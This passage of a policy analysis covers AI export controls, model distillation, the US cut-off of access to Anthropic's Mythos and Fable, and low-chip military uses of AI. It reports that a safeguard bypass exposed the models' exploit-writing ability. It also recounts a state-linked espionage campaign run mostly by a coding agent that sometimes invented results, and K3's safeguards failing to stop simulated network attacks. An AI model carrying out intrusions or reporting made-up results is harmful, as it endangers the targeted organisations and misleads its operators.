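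Distillation lets developers use paid access to another company's model to train their own. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of this method. A developer still needs chips to train the new model, but it can build on the other company's much larger effort. Keeping H100s out of China does little to prevent distillation as long as Chinese companies can reach American models.

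Chatham House therefore wants governments to control how people use models as well as where chips go, for instance by limiting what users can request and at what scale. It also points out that smaller models, which run on fewer or weaker chips, are often good enough for a specific job. A country that uses such models widely across its economy could gain more from AI than one would expect from its stock of chips.

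### When Washington restricted two models

Governments can also cut off access to models, much faster than they can reduce a country's stock of chips. The US Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in a letter on 12 June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* says the reported trigger was the discovery of a way around their safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

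The letter covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Businesses in allied countries lost tools they had built into their daily work. On 26 June, a further letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards before foreign users regained access to it on 1 July.

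Nothing an importing country could do would have kept Fable running, so its acceptance, money and electricity were irrelevant. The exporter-side explanation is therefore stronger for the most capable American models, which users reach only over a network, than it is for chips. A country that loses access to Fable has nothing left to use, whereas one cut off from new chips can keep using those it already has.

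BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights in November 2026, but the June letter relied on broader export powers that are still in force. Other leading American developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve or reject customers for their most advanced systems.

Downloaded models are safer from such orders, because no government can recall every copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares them with encryption software, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s before largely giving up by 2000. But this protects only models that are already public. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop the next ones from being released abroad. A country relying on K3 would then still have a working model, but it would fall further behind newer models each month.

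Fear of a cut-off may change where countries get their AI. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Satellite navigation offers a precedent, since Europe, Russia and China all spent heavily on their own systems rather than rely on the American one. Few countries could do the same with AI, because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that smaller states run downloaded models on hardware they control, and pool resources for anything larger. Serving a whole population this way would take many chips, which again raises the questions of eligibility, money and power.

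### Military uses that need few chips

National chip totals are an especially poor guide to some military and intelligence uses. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and succeeded in only a few cases. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data, but the operators had to check its output because it sometimes invented results. The attackers needed access to an American model, so China's own stock of chips hardly mattered.

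Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. A thousand attempts would cost roughly as much as three H200s. No public model finished that simulation, but the tests of K3 four months later showed that even a downloadable model could sometimes break through a weakly defended network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. An intelligence service could run K3 on a single server, where no American company would see its use.

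Other uses also need few chips. A Chinese ministry's institute, for example, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Large stocks matter more to a state that wants to train its own leading model or keep thousands of agents working for months. The gap between K3 and the best American models in the network test suggests that a state with access to stronger models would also have a real advantage in cyber operations. But a government could attempt a campaign like the one in 2025 with a few rented or smuggled servers, whatever its country's share of the world's chips.
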